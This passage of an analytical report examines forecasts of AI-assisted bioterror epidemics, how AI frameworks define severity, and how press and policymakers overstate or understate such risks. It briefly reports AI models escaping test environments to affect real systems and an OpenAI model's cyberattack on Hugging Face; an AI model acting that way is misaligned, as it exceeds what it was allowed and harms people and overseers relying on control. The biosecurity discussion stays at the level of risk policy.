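A forecaster with these numbers who learns that AI has passed the test must either move to 1.5% or decide that passing the test matters less than they thought, and they should be able to explain which they have done. The superforecasters' medians, 0.38% overall and 0.7% given the condition, restrict P(C) less, allowing it to be as high as 54%.

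The rule applies to one person's beliefs, but group medians can violate it because the median for each question can come from a different person. Each of the three invented forecasters below is consistent.

| Forecaster | P(C) | Risk if C | Risk if not C | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| B | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| C | 50% | 3% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Median of each column | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

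The group's medians match the survey's, at 0.3% for the overall risk and 1.5% for the conditional risk, but its median probability for the condition is 50%, well above the limit of 20%. Putting the medians into the formula gives an overall risk of 0.8%, which none of the three forecasters believes. The published medians therefore cannot establish whether the experts were consistent. They also do not show that a typical expert thought AI would raise the risk fivefold. In this group, only forecaster B has a conditional figure of 1.5%, and it is more than six times B's overall figure.

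### A second survey

Parry and colleagues began their survey after August 2025, months after o3 had passed the test. They questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' forecast before they assumed anything about AI. If the earlier conditional forecasts had still held, the median should have been between the superforecasters' 0.7% and the experts' 1.5%.

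This is the best evidence against reading 1.5% as the experts' current view, but it has several possible explanations. The two surveys may have had mostly different respondents, and some of them may not have known about the test result. Others may have known and decided that it mattered less than people had assumed, or that new safeguards made up for it. Asking about a specific ability may also lead people to exaggerate its importance by drawing attention to it. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

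Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to predict the laboratory trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists' median forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. The groups were too small for any of these differences to be statistically significant.

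Forecasters have therefore made mistakes in both directions. In the first survey, they underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult virology test, and correcting that mistake makes an epidemic seem more likely. In the second, they overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, and correcting that makes an epidemic seem less likely. A critic who mentions only one mistake can make the forecasters look complacent or alarmist.

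Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of answers narrowed considerably. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about epidemics.

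In the most useful part of the survey, respondents forecast the risk of an outbreak given hypothetical results from repeating the trial with newer models. If 5% of novices succeeded with AI, the median forecast was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecast was 0.7%, and if 50% succeeded with AI, it was 1.3%. So when novices' success rate rose fivefold, the forecast risk roughly doubled. These forecasts are close to what we would expect if respondents attributed about a third of the 0.3% to people whose chances rise in proportion to novices' success, and the rest to accidents, states and trained attackers. That split would give forecasts of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%.

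Respondents did not expect results like these soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, the trial would give little reason to raise the risk estimate this decade. But the first survey's respondents were also confident that AI would improve slowly, and were proved wrong within months.

### The 2022 tournament

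The institute had asked about biological weapons before chatbots became widely used. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers.

Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports how many biological attacks with at least 100,000 deaths superforecasters and biological risk specialists expected by 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by non-state actors. Spread evenly over about 28 years, these come to roughly 0.5% and 0.14% a year. The superforecasters saw states as the main danger, which may be one reason another group of superforecasters later gave a probability of only 0.7% even if AI passed a virology test. The specialists' median was zero for both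 kinds of attacker, although they expected more attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did.

The tournament's two figures add up to almost 0.7% a year. In the 2025 survey, superforecasters gave 0.38% before any assumption about AI, even though that question seems to cover more kinds of event. The people and the wording were different, and adding medians is only approximate, but the gap between the two answers is almost as large as the effect superforecasters attributed to AI passing the virology test. Forecasts of very rare events can depend heavily on whether a question asks about a single year or several decades.

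The teams' written arguments help explain why the numbers are so unstable. No biological weapon is known to have killed 100,000 people, so most forecasters started from a historical rate of zero and had to decide how far above it to set their forecasts. Most teams thought technology would make it easier to create or alter pathogens. Many also doubted that anyone would want a weapon they could not aim when other weapons were available. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen both deadly and contagious enough, and about whether anyone who had one would manage to use it.

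The specialists' overall forecast was also hard to reconcile with their forecasts for specific causes. They gave a median probability of 10.25% that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, compared with the superforecasters' 4%. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and weapons use, two possible causes of such an event. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the separate causes, or that the specialists may have had in mind a cause the tournament did not ask about. The specialists' medians are also weak evidence about the field, because there were very few specialists and they included graduate students and people recruited for their interest in existential risk.

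### What anyone can check

People can check the parts of these forecasts about tests and trials, such as the date when AI would match the virologists and the success rate in the laboratory. They can check forecasts about later trials only if someone runs those trials, and METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, warns that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles.

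The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, which gives no general reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.7% to the experts' 1.5%. A good record on such questions is some reason to trust a forecaster, but it does not show who is better at judging rare disasters.

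The probability of an epidemic is almost impossible to check. If someone thinks 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely to be the right figure for 2028, and the year passes without an epidemic, they should favour 0.3% by only 50.3% to 49.7%. If the rates stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, but only if people could agree that humans had caused it. The tournament's rules covered such disputes about laboratory leaks. If a panel of experts thought there was a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event.

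Cybersecurity may be an easier place to test the general method. Murray and colleagues (2025) asked experts to translate AI benchmark scores into estimates of cyber risk, which Righetti counts among the few attempts to turn capability results into risk estimates. Because cyberattacks are common, researchers could in principle compare these estimates with records of real incidents and learn whether experts tend to read too much into a benchmark. A clear failure would be a reason to doubt the method for epidemics too, though success would not prove that it works there, because the obstacles are different.

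Nobody can check the fivefold increase, because nobody will see a 2028 in which AI never passed the virology test. However, the institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to learn whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted. If most of them now gave about 1.5%, their conditional forecasts would have been a good guide to their later opinions, though both could still be wrong about the risk of an epidemic.

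## How severity is described without numbers

Forecasters have to decide what counts as an epidemic, so Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute each chose a minimum death toll. Writers who make no forecast don't need a number, and many describe severity with words such as "catastrophic", "severe", "mass-casualty", "large-scale" and "high-consequence".

### What the words cover

Some of these words have no fixed size even in professional use. Emergency services call an incident mass-casualty when the injured outnumber the staff and equipment available to treat them, so a coach crash in a rural area can qualify. "Large-scale" is also relative. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" without specifying a number of victims or systems. Pannu and colleagues use "high-consequence" in their title to describe biological capabilities rather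 than events, although the consequences depend on how someone uses those capabilities.

"Catastrophic" and "severe" are more likely to come with a definition. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) defines "catastrophic and existential risks" as those with major consequences that are "widespread and difficult to reverse" and that potentially threaten humanity's long-term survival and development. It gives no number. Read strictly, the definition would exclude an epidemic that killed two million people and then ended, because it would not threaten humanity's survival. But "potentially" could be read loosely enough to include almost any contagious disease.

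Developers are more specific, though not always consistent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of the company's safety rules, defined "catastrophic risk" as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm to or the death of "many individuals". The next version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the term "severe harm" instead and replaces "many individuals" with "thousands of people" killed or gravely injured, but keeps the same financial figure.

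This definition may change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 update as the basis for classifying the company's newest model.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower bar. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

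The table sets these definitions beside the cut-offs that forecasters have used.

| Where the definition comes from | Term | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | Catastrophic and existential risks | No number | No number |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* | Catastrophic risk | "Many individuals" killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
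| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet SB 53 | Systemic risk, including risks of severe harm | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Righetti | Epidemic | More than 10,000 deaths within three years | None |
| Williams, Righetti and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic | More than 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion |
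| 2022 forecasting tournament | Engineered pathogen that kills over 1% of humanity | About 80 million deaths within five years | None |

The highest death toll in the table is more than a million times the lowest. Even the single word "severe" can cover a huge range. Under one of OpenAI's frameworks, "severe harm" includes an incident with 51 deaths. In the other, OpenAI warns that a model able to help create a new and highly dangerous agent could lead to "millions of deaths". An event that killed two million people would be about 40,000 times as deadly as the one that killed 51, but both could correctly be called "severe".

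Harm can meet the higher threshold without meeting the lower one. A toxin that gravely injured 5,000 people and killed 40 would cause severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework* but fall short of the 50 deaths in the other document. A series of 100 attacks that each killed 30 people would also fall short, because the 50 deaths must occur in a single incident. The combined 3,000 deaths might count as "thousands" under the *Preparedness Framework*, which does not specify whether to add incidents together.

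OpenAI's capability threshold for helping novices has the same wording in both frameworks, even though the smallest harms they cover differ greatly in size. The threshold concerns help with "known biological or chemical threats", which range from a toxin used on a few people to a contagious virus. A finding that a model has crossed the threshold therefore gives very little information about how many people might die.

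### Past attacks and the sizes of epidemics

By one count, biological terrorism caused nine deaths between 1970 and 2019, or about one every five and a half years. In Righetti's model, the expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year even without help from AI, roughly 11,000 times the historical average.

These figures are compatible because the nine deaths came from attacks that did not start an epidemic, while Righetti counts only attacks that do. At his baseline probability of 0.15% a year, the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic is about 93%, and even at 1% a year it would be about 61%. The historical record is good evidence that a typical biological attack kills few people or nobody, but very weak evidence about how many the worst would kill.

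The natural epidemics behind Righetti's death toll have heavy-tailed sizes, which means that a few enormous events account for much of the total harm. Marani and colleagues, whose study he used, looked at epidemics since 1600 and found that their sizes follow a Pareto distribution. In this distribution, the share of epidemics that kill more than *x* people is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

where *m* is the smallest epidemic counted and α determines how quickly large epidemics become rare. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail.

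As an invented example, suppose *m* is 10,000 deaths, α is 0.5, and the curve is cut off at one billion deaths. Half of all epidemics then kill fewer than about 40,000 people, but the average death toll is 3.2 million, about 80 times as high. Only about 0.7% of epidemics kill more than 100 million people, yet they account for more than two thirds of that average. Without them, the average falls to one million.

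Righetti found a similar drop. Most of the estimates he compared, which were based on real epidemics and on forecasts, put the average toll between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he excluded events with more than 100 million deaths, the range fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. An analyst's view of whether such events are possible can therefore change the average more than evidence about ordinary epidemics does.

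Estimates of deaths also depend on what is counted and over what period. Marani and colleagues measured an average of 2.2 million deaths per year. Righetti assumed that an epidemic lasts two years, which gives 4.4 million deaths, but three years would give 6.6 million. He left a third source, on twentieth-century influenza pandemics, out of the ranges above. It implies about 20 million deaths per event, but it covers only outbreaks that had already become pandemics, so its average should be higher. For COVID-19, he cites 2.5 million recorded deaths in the first 72 weeks and 20 million excess deaths over three years.

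It is also unclear how well natural epidemics represent deliberate ones. Righetti points out that attackers might choose the easiest virus to make rather than the deadliest, but that their intent to cause harm makes the mildest outcomes less likely. Forecasters in the survey by Williams and colleagues, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data imply. Righetti suggests that a virus capable of killing that many people may be much harder to design. The forecasters agreed with him overall on the size of epidemics, but they had seen the historical estimates before they answered, so their agreement is not independent support.

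For his own model, Righetti chose an average of 2.5 million deaths and a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. If the death tolls follow a lognormal distribution, this range implies a median of about one million and an average of about 2.7 million. A few very large epidemics therefore raise the average, and most epidemics in the model would kill fewer than 2.5 million people.

### Severity and expected deaths

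Kaplan and Garrick objected that expected deaths can hide large differences in severity. For example, a 1% chance each year of an epidemic that kills 1.4 million people has the same expected deaths as a disease that is certain to kill 14,000 people every year. Over a decade, the disease would kill 140,000 people. The epidemic would have about a 90% chance of not happening in that time, but if it happened, it would kill ten times as many.

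Governments would prepare for these two dangers differently. Hospitals can plan staff and beds around a steady 14,000 deaths a year, but 1.4 million deaths in a short period could overwhelm them, and patients with other illnesses might die for lack of care. Expected deaths are more useful for dividing a prevention budget among many causes of death. Righetti makes this kind of comparison when he judges that the baseline risk of epidemic terrorism is "much below other public health priorities". Someone could agree with him and still want vaccines and protective equipment ready for the rare year with an epidemic.

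Righetti conflates the two ideas when he claims that his main AI scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he gives as $100 billion. In that scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. He multiplies this number by $8.75 million, a value the US government uses in cost-benefit analysis for preventing one death, and gets about $105 billion.

The comparison does not work. OpenAI's figure is "hundreds of billions" of dollars, so $105 billion is too low. OpenAI also lists deaths separately from economic damage, and Righetti's total consists entirely of deaths converted into money. More importantly, OpenAI's definition describes an outcome, while $105 billion is an outcome weighted by its probability. In most years, nobody in Righetti's model would die in an epidemic of this kind, but if one started, it would eventually kill more than 10,000 people and probably far more.

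Even if OpenAI had meant an expected value, the answer would depend on whether Righetti used medians or means. His figure of 12,000 is the difference between two medians. Under the same lognormal assumption, the difference between the means would be about 50,000 deaths a year, or more than $400 billion, which would pass the financial test that the scenario fails with the published figures.

A much simpler argument supports Righetti's conclusion. Every epidemic in his model kills more than 10,000 people, so all of them count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, including those in the baseline, where AI gives no help. In this scenario, AI makes severe harm more likely but not more severe. Whether the increase is acceptable depends on a risk threshold, a level of likelihood and severity that a decision-maker will not accept, and OpenAI's definition does not include one.

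Righetti also claims that the scenario would move epidemic terrorism into a more concerning category in frameworks such as the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of the main emergencies the country could face. The register rates likelihood and impact separately. The claim is more plausible than the one about OpenAI's definition, as long as it is read as a change in likelihood. The average toll is 2.5 million in both the baseline and the AI scenario, so the impact rating should not change.

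Severity does change in another of Righetti's scenarios, where AI also helps to identify viruses that could cause an epidemic comparable to COVID-19. The yearly probability of an epidemic is 1.3%, slightly above the 1.05% in the main AI scenario. But the average toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million, and expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. Someone who looked only at the probabilities would think the two scenarios were almost equally bad.

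### What a severity rating describes

Many reports rate whole categories of risk rather than particular events. A category such as "biological misuse" includes both a poisoning by one person and a pandemic, so whoever assigns a single rating must choose whether it describes the worst case, the typical case or the average. In the invented example above, the worst case is one billion deaths, the typical case is 40,000 and the average is 3.2 million. One honest writer could call the category an existential threat based on the worst case, while another could use the same data to call it a serious but familiar disaster based on the typical case.

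The World Internet Conference rates the severity of five categories of AI risk in words, and its descriptions do not all measure the same thing.

| Category | Severity, as worded | What the words describe |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | "Substantial actual harm; incident numbers continue to rise rapidly" | Harm so far, and how often incidents happen |
| Information integrity | "Substantial actual harm with an expanding reach" | Harm so far, and its trend |
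| Critical systems | "Increasing harm and potentially significant impacts" | A trend, and possible future harm |
| Social cognition and structure | "Limited current harm; impacts accumulate over time" | Present harm, and how it builds up |
| Catastrophic and existential | "Actual harms are emerging; potential consequences are severe" | Present harm, and possible future harm |

The first row includes the number of incidents, which measures frequency rather than severity. That number is also uncertain because it comes from media reports, and the World Internet Conference cautions that growth in the records does not necessarily mean growth in actual incidents. In the last row, the "actual harms" are probably the cases in which AI models left their test environments and affected real systems. These are the only real events described under that heading, and they are far from catastrophic in the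 ordinary sense.

Biological weapons fall under two rows. "Access to dangerous knowledge" belongs to misuse and crime, where most of the evidence concerns fraud and cyberattacks, while the spread of dangerous capabilities belongs to catastrophic risk. A reader who looked up biological misuse in the first row would find "substantial actual harm", which is true of AI-assisted fraud but not of AI-assisted epidemics. The last row lists "severe" potential consequences. The two ratings differ mainly because the first describes harm that has already happened and the second describes harm that could happen.

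The World Internet Conference sets priorities using a clearer scheme with two dimensions, urgency and potential consequences. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it. This dimension is closest to a worst-case rating, but it has no numerical thresholds, so it is unclear how unlikely a case can be and still count. Urgency combines how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how much time there is to intervene, so it is not a substitute for likelihood either. For example, an attack that has never happened could be urgent because its harm would spread quickly, however improbable the attack was.

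OpenAI uses the worst possible outcomes mainly to decide what to test. One of its conditions for tracking a capability closely is a "plausible threat model" that would create severe harm. It also gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because biological threats have "higher potential severity". This is sensible because a category that includes one plausible disaster deserves attention even if most events in it would be small. It becomes misleading only if someone reads the choice of tests as an estimate of what a typical attack would do.

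Raters could avoid most of this confusion by giving a point on the curve. In the invented example, one epidemic in 20 kills more than about 3.6 million people. This is more informative than "potentially catastrophic", and nobody has to decide what the worst imaginable epidemic would be.

### The case for words

The best argument for describing severity in words is that nobody has good data on these events. No terrorist has caused an epidemic on this scale, and estimates for natural epidemics depend on how analysts treat the largest ones. A figure such as 2.5 million deaths can seem more certain than it is, especially when other writers repeat it without its range, which spans a factor of 100. Readers can also mistake an error for data. Righetti labels the lower end of his range, 100,000 deaths, as "Ebola", but the largest Ebola epidemic had about 11,000 reported deaths.

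Researchers who study terrorism share some of this caution. According to Righetti, many of them think risk analysis for such rare attacks should be "semi-quantitative", with numbers alongside qualitative judgment. But he also quotes a criticism that the terrorism literature makes "rather vague and imprecise predictions". A prediction of a "major" attack is hard to prove wrong, because almost any attack could be called major afterwards.

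The lack of data is a much better reason to avoid estimates than to avoid definitions. An analyst has to know something about viruses, public health measures and attackers to estimate that an attack would kill 2.5 million people, but a writer can define "catastrophic" as more than 100,000 deaths just by choosing a threshold. Readers can then disagree about how likely such an event is while agreeing on what they are discussing. The threshold will be arbitrary, and 99,000 deaths would obviously be a catastrophe too, but if the word is left undefined, each reader will assume a different threshold.

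Words are better than death counts for describing harms other than deaths. Righetti's headline figures cover only deaths, although he notes that epidemics also cause illness, economic losses and damage to education. An attack that killed few people could still close schools and hospitals for months or make a city centre unusable. The World Internet Conference's criteria of reach, duration and reversibility describe such an event better than its death toll does. They would be even more useful with rough quantities, such as the number of people affected or the months before normal life resumed.

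Security is also a reason to be vague about some details, as Righetti was about which viruses might be suitable. A public table of expected tolls for individual pathogens could help an attacker choose one. A range for epidemics in general avoids this problem because it draws on published history and does not single out a pathogen.

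## How policymakers and the press draw risk conclusions

In July 2025, TIME reported the Forecasting Research Institute's survey under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The median expert's forecast of the annual risk did rise fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. But the headline gives no starting value, so readers can't tell whether the risk rose to 1.5% or 50%. It also omits that the higher forecast assumed AI could match a top team of virologists on a test, that experts forecast 0.4% with safeguards in place, and that forecasters disagreed widely.

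Shortening "human-caused pandemics" to "pandemics" also changes the size of the claim. Suppose natural pandemics have a 2% chance of starting in any year, and AI raises the chance of a human-caused one from 0.3% to 1.5%. Human-caused pandemics become five times as likely, but the chance of any pandemic rises from about 2.3% to 3.5%, which makes it only about one and a half times as likely.

The article itself is more careful. It gives both percentages, the condition, and the figure with safeguards, and it warns that very rare events are hard to forecast. But it gives no range, and its first sentence claims that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely "than they were just a year ago". The experts had made two forecasts for 2028, one of which assumed that AI would pass the test, and the article presented the difference between them as a change over time. TIME's newsletter called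 the results "the first hard numbers" on the subject, though they were the median forecasts of 46 people.

A headline could include the starting value and be only three words longer than the original: "AI Could Raise Yearly Risk of Human-Made Epidemic From 0.3% to 1.5%, Experts Predict." Readers can still work out the ratio. The headline still lacks the condition, which is harder to fit in.

### From "could not rule out" to "the capability exists"

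Many other writers have repeated a sentence from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), so it is easy to follow how it changed. The report says that companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing "could not rule out the possibility that they could meaningfully help novices" develop biological weapons.

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a copy of the press release, keeps the wording almost unchanged. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) reports that developers were unable to rule out that models "could help novices create biological weapons". It omits the word "meaningfully", as does the safety report's own executive summary, so the developers seem unable to rule out even slight help.

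The University of Virginia commentary, *Biological risk and the AI capability shift*, keeps the phrase "couldn't rule out" but claims at the start that earlier concerns "have materialized into concrete developments". Some have; for example, researchers used AI to design the whole genome of a modified virus, though one that infects bacteria. But a developer that cannot rule out an ability has not shown that its model has it. The commentary also treats o3's score on the virology test as showing that the model has "tacit, hands-on knowledge" that used to take years in a laboratory to gain. The test consists of written questions, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, most novices who used high-scoring models still failed. The commentary does end by calling for laboratory studies of how much AI helps people.

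A small blog, Intelligibberish, overstates the report's findings the most. Its *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) quotes the "could not exclude" sentence under the heading "The Models They Couldn't Release", although the developers did release the models. It then says the report makes clear "that the capability exists", but the report does not establish this.

Summaries for professional readers vary too. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, keeps the "substantial uncertainty" about how much these capabilities increase real-world risk. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, written for security managers, attributes the uncertainty partly to the risk that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish their results, could inadvertently break national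 security laws or treaties.

Fattahi (2026), in a briefing for the think tank BISI, keeps the phrase "could not rule out" but omits the uncertainty about real-world biological risk. Fattahi applies BISI's scale of probability words to political events, calling a summit declaration "almost certain" and immediate calls for faster regulation "likely" in response to the findings on deepfakes and biological misuse. Fattahi does not apply the scale to a biological attack or otherwise indicate how likely one is.

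The UK AI Security Institute warned that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* "should not be read as a forecast". The institute's parent department similarly omitted this caveat when it told Parliament that the report outlines how AI risks "are expected to develop in the future", in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### From a capability to a policy

In a short passage on biosecurity, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It recommends that institutions with federal research funding be required to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The passage does not estimate how many malicious actors there are or how many of them screening would stop.

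The recommendation may still be sound. Screening can also stop people who don't use AI, and experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected screening and protections on models together to remove most of the added risk. But this argument for screening depends on it being cheap and effective, and the AI Action Plan's warning about new pathways isn't evidence of either.

In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, a set of slides for the California State Assembly, Esvelt (2025) told legislators in May 2025 that current models gave "limited aid to most malicious actors". Esvelt, an MIT biologist speaking in a personal capacity, thought substantial uplift was "likely within 1-3 years" if progress continued at the same rate. The slides list whistleblower protections, compulsory safety tests with public reports, and legal liability as possible regulations. They give no probability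 of an attack, and "likely" refers only to uplift.

The cases for compulsory tests and for liability depend to different degrees on the missing probability of an attack. Developers would pay for tests every year, whether or not anyone attempted an attack, so the case for tests is stronger if attacks are more likely. Liability requires less foresight from legislators, because courts consider it after harm has happened. However, liability might not deter a company that could not pay damages for thousands of deaths.

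Senator Maria Cantwell used a shorter version of the argument at a hearing in July 2026. She started with a cyberattack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, then said that "AI can design viruses, toxins, biological weapons" and went on to discuss regulation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). The cyberattack had happened, whereas the second statement is a capability claim. The AI-designed virus that infects bacteria supports part of that claim, but nobody can know that a design works as a weapon until someone has made and tested it. Listeners who hear the two statements together may assume that the evidence for them is equally strong.

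SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several tests into one score, which has risen over successive generations of models. From this rise, SecureBio concludes that the federal government should support independent testing and keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. A reader commenting below the essay asks how anyone could prove that a model with a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. More testing could help answer that question. Restricting access is harder to justify before there is an answer, because it would immediately inconvenience legitimate researchers.

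Pannu (2025) put the steps in a better order in testimony to a House committee. The testimony asks Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, identify the few biological models that "pose societal risks", so that targeted risk assessment can follow. Saying that these models pose risks assumes part of what the assessment should find out. But under this procedure, concern about a model leads to a risk assessment before anyone decides what to restrict.

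### The missing premises

Adding a premise would fix most of these arguments, if there were evidence for it. The same is true of reassuring arguments, which often start from a study that found no effect or from the absence of past attacks.

| Starting point | Conclusion | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help someone make a weapon | Someone will use it to make one | Some people want to, and lack of this help is what stops them |
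| An attack is five times as likely | An attack is likely | The starting probability was already substantial |
| A model has crossed a capability threshold | An attack is probable | People with that level of help often attempt attacks and succeed |
| An attack could kill millions | Governments must act whatever the odds | Action is cheap, or the probability is high enough to justify its cost |
| No attack has happened | The risk is low | There have been enough opportunities to see one, and conditions have not changed |
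| The size of the risk is uncertain | The risk is low | The evidence excludes the higher estimates |
| A study found no significant effect | AI does not help | The study was large enough to detect help that matters |

### Severity without likelihood

When a possible harm is extreme, its likelihood matters more. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a speaker relays a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that individuals might develop biological weapons "capable of killing millions", or in the worst case destroy all life on Earth. If the yearly chance of killing all eight billion people were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths a year. At one in 10,000, it would be 800,000. A policymaker who knows only the severity cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

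Even when experts give a probability, it may cover too broad an event to be informative about biology. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 24 categories of AI risk. They thought 18 of these, including "weapons and cyberattacks", had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly seven times the 0.3% that biosecurity experts gave for a human-caused epidemic.

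The two figures describe different events. The MIT study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Someone could therefore expect a very expensive cyberattack, think a biological attack almost impossible, and still put the probability for the whole category above 10%. A newspaper that applied the figure to biological weapons alone would be reporting a forecast that the study did not collect.

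### Reassuring conclusions

In September 2026 the Press Association covered a briefing by scientists at Imperial College London. *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus* (Pickover) reports their view that an AI-created virus was "highly unlikely" to cause human extinction. They also said people still need to be "quite technologically sophisticated" to engineer pathogens with AI.

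The scientists' statements do not show that AI adds little to the risk of epidemics, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion. An epidemic could kill millions of people without coming close to human extinction. A virus designed by AI is also only one route to an epidemic; in Righetti's model, AI helps people make viruses that already exist. Even a correct ranking of two risks does not show how large either one is. If bird flu had a 3% chance of causing a pandemic next year and AI-assisted attackers had a 1.5% chance, bird flu would be the bigger threat, but both would be alarming. The scientists also expected the barriers to fall and called for protections.

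The absence of past attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an event has not happened in 50 years, the usual 95% upper limit on its yearly probability is about 6%, because at that rate there is still a 5% chance of 50 years without one. Other evidence can justify a much lower estimate than the record alone can. Most of those years also came before AI could help anyone with biology.

Esvelt's slides explain a related problem with studies that find no effect. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students spent an hour each on research tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Esvelt summarises the result as "No significant increase from GPT-4", but adds that there was no significant evidence of equivalence either. To show equivalence, researchers must decide the largest difference they would consider unimportant,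 then collect enough data to exclude anything larger. To support its claim that models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, RAND needed a test of this kind.

People also treat uncertainty about a risk as evidence that the risk is low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, a quarter of respondents put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. An official who says that the risk is unproven and therefore low has accepted the lower estimates without giving a reason to reject the higher ones. Planning only for the 1% is also a mistake, because it ignores the lower estimates.

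### Experiments on vivid risks

Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) mentions that experts "hotly" debate how significant the risk of a catastrophic laboratory accident is, then says there are "plenty of grim scenarios". In one, an attacker causes mass casualties with an AI-enabled weapon. Psychologists have found two effects that could make readers remember the scenario better than the doubt about its likelihood.

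The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to pay little attention to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. Other participants were asked about a painful electric shock, and their median answers were $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. The same increase in probability made the median 18 times as high for the loss but less than one and a half times as high for the shock.

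The participants seem to have cared mainly about whether a shock was possible. "Could not rule out" means only that something is possible, so a reader who reacts as they did may find it almost as worrying as a high probability.

The second effect is that added detail can make a scenario seem more probable, although extra conditions never raise its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on participants at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.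 A suspension with an invasion cannot be more probable than a suspension, because it is one way a suspension could happen.

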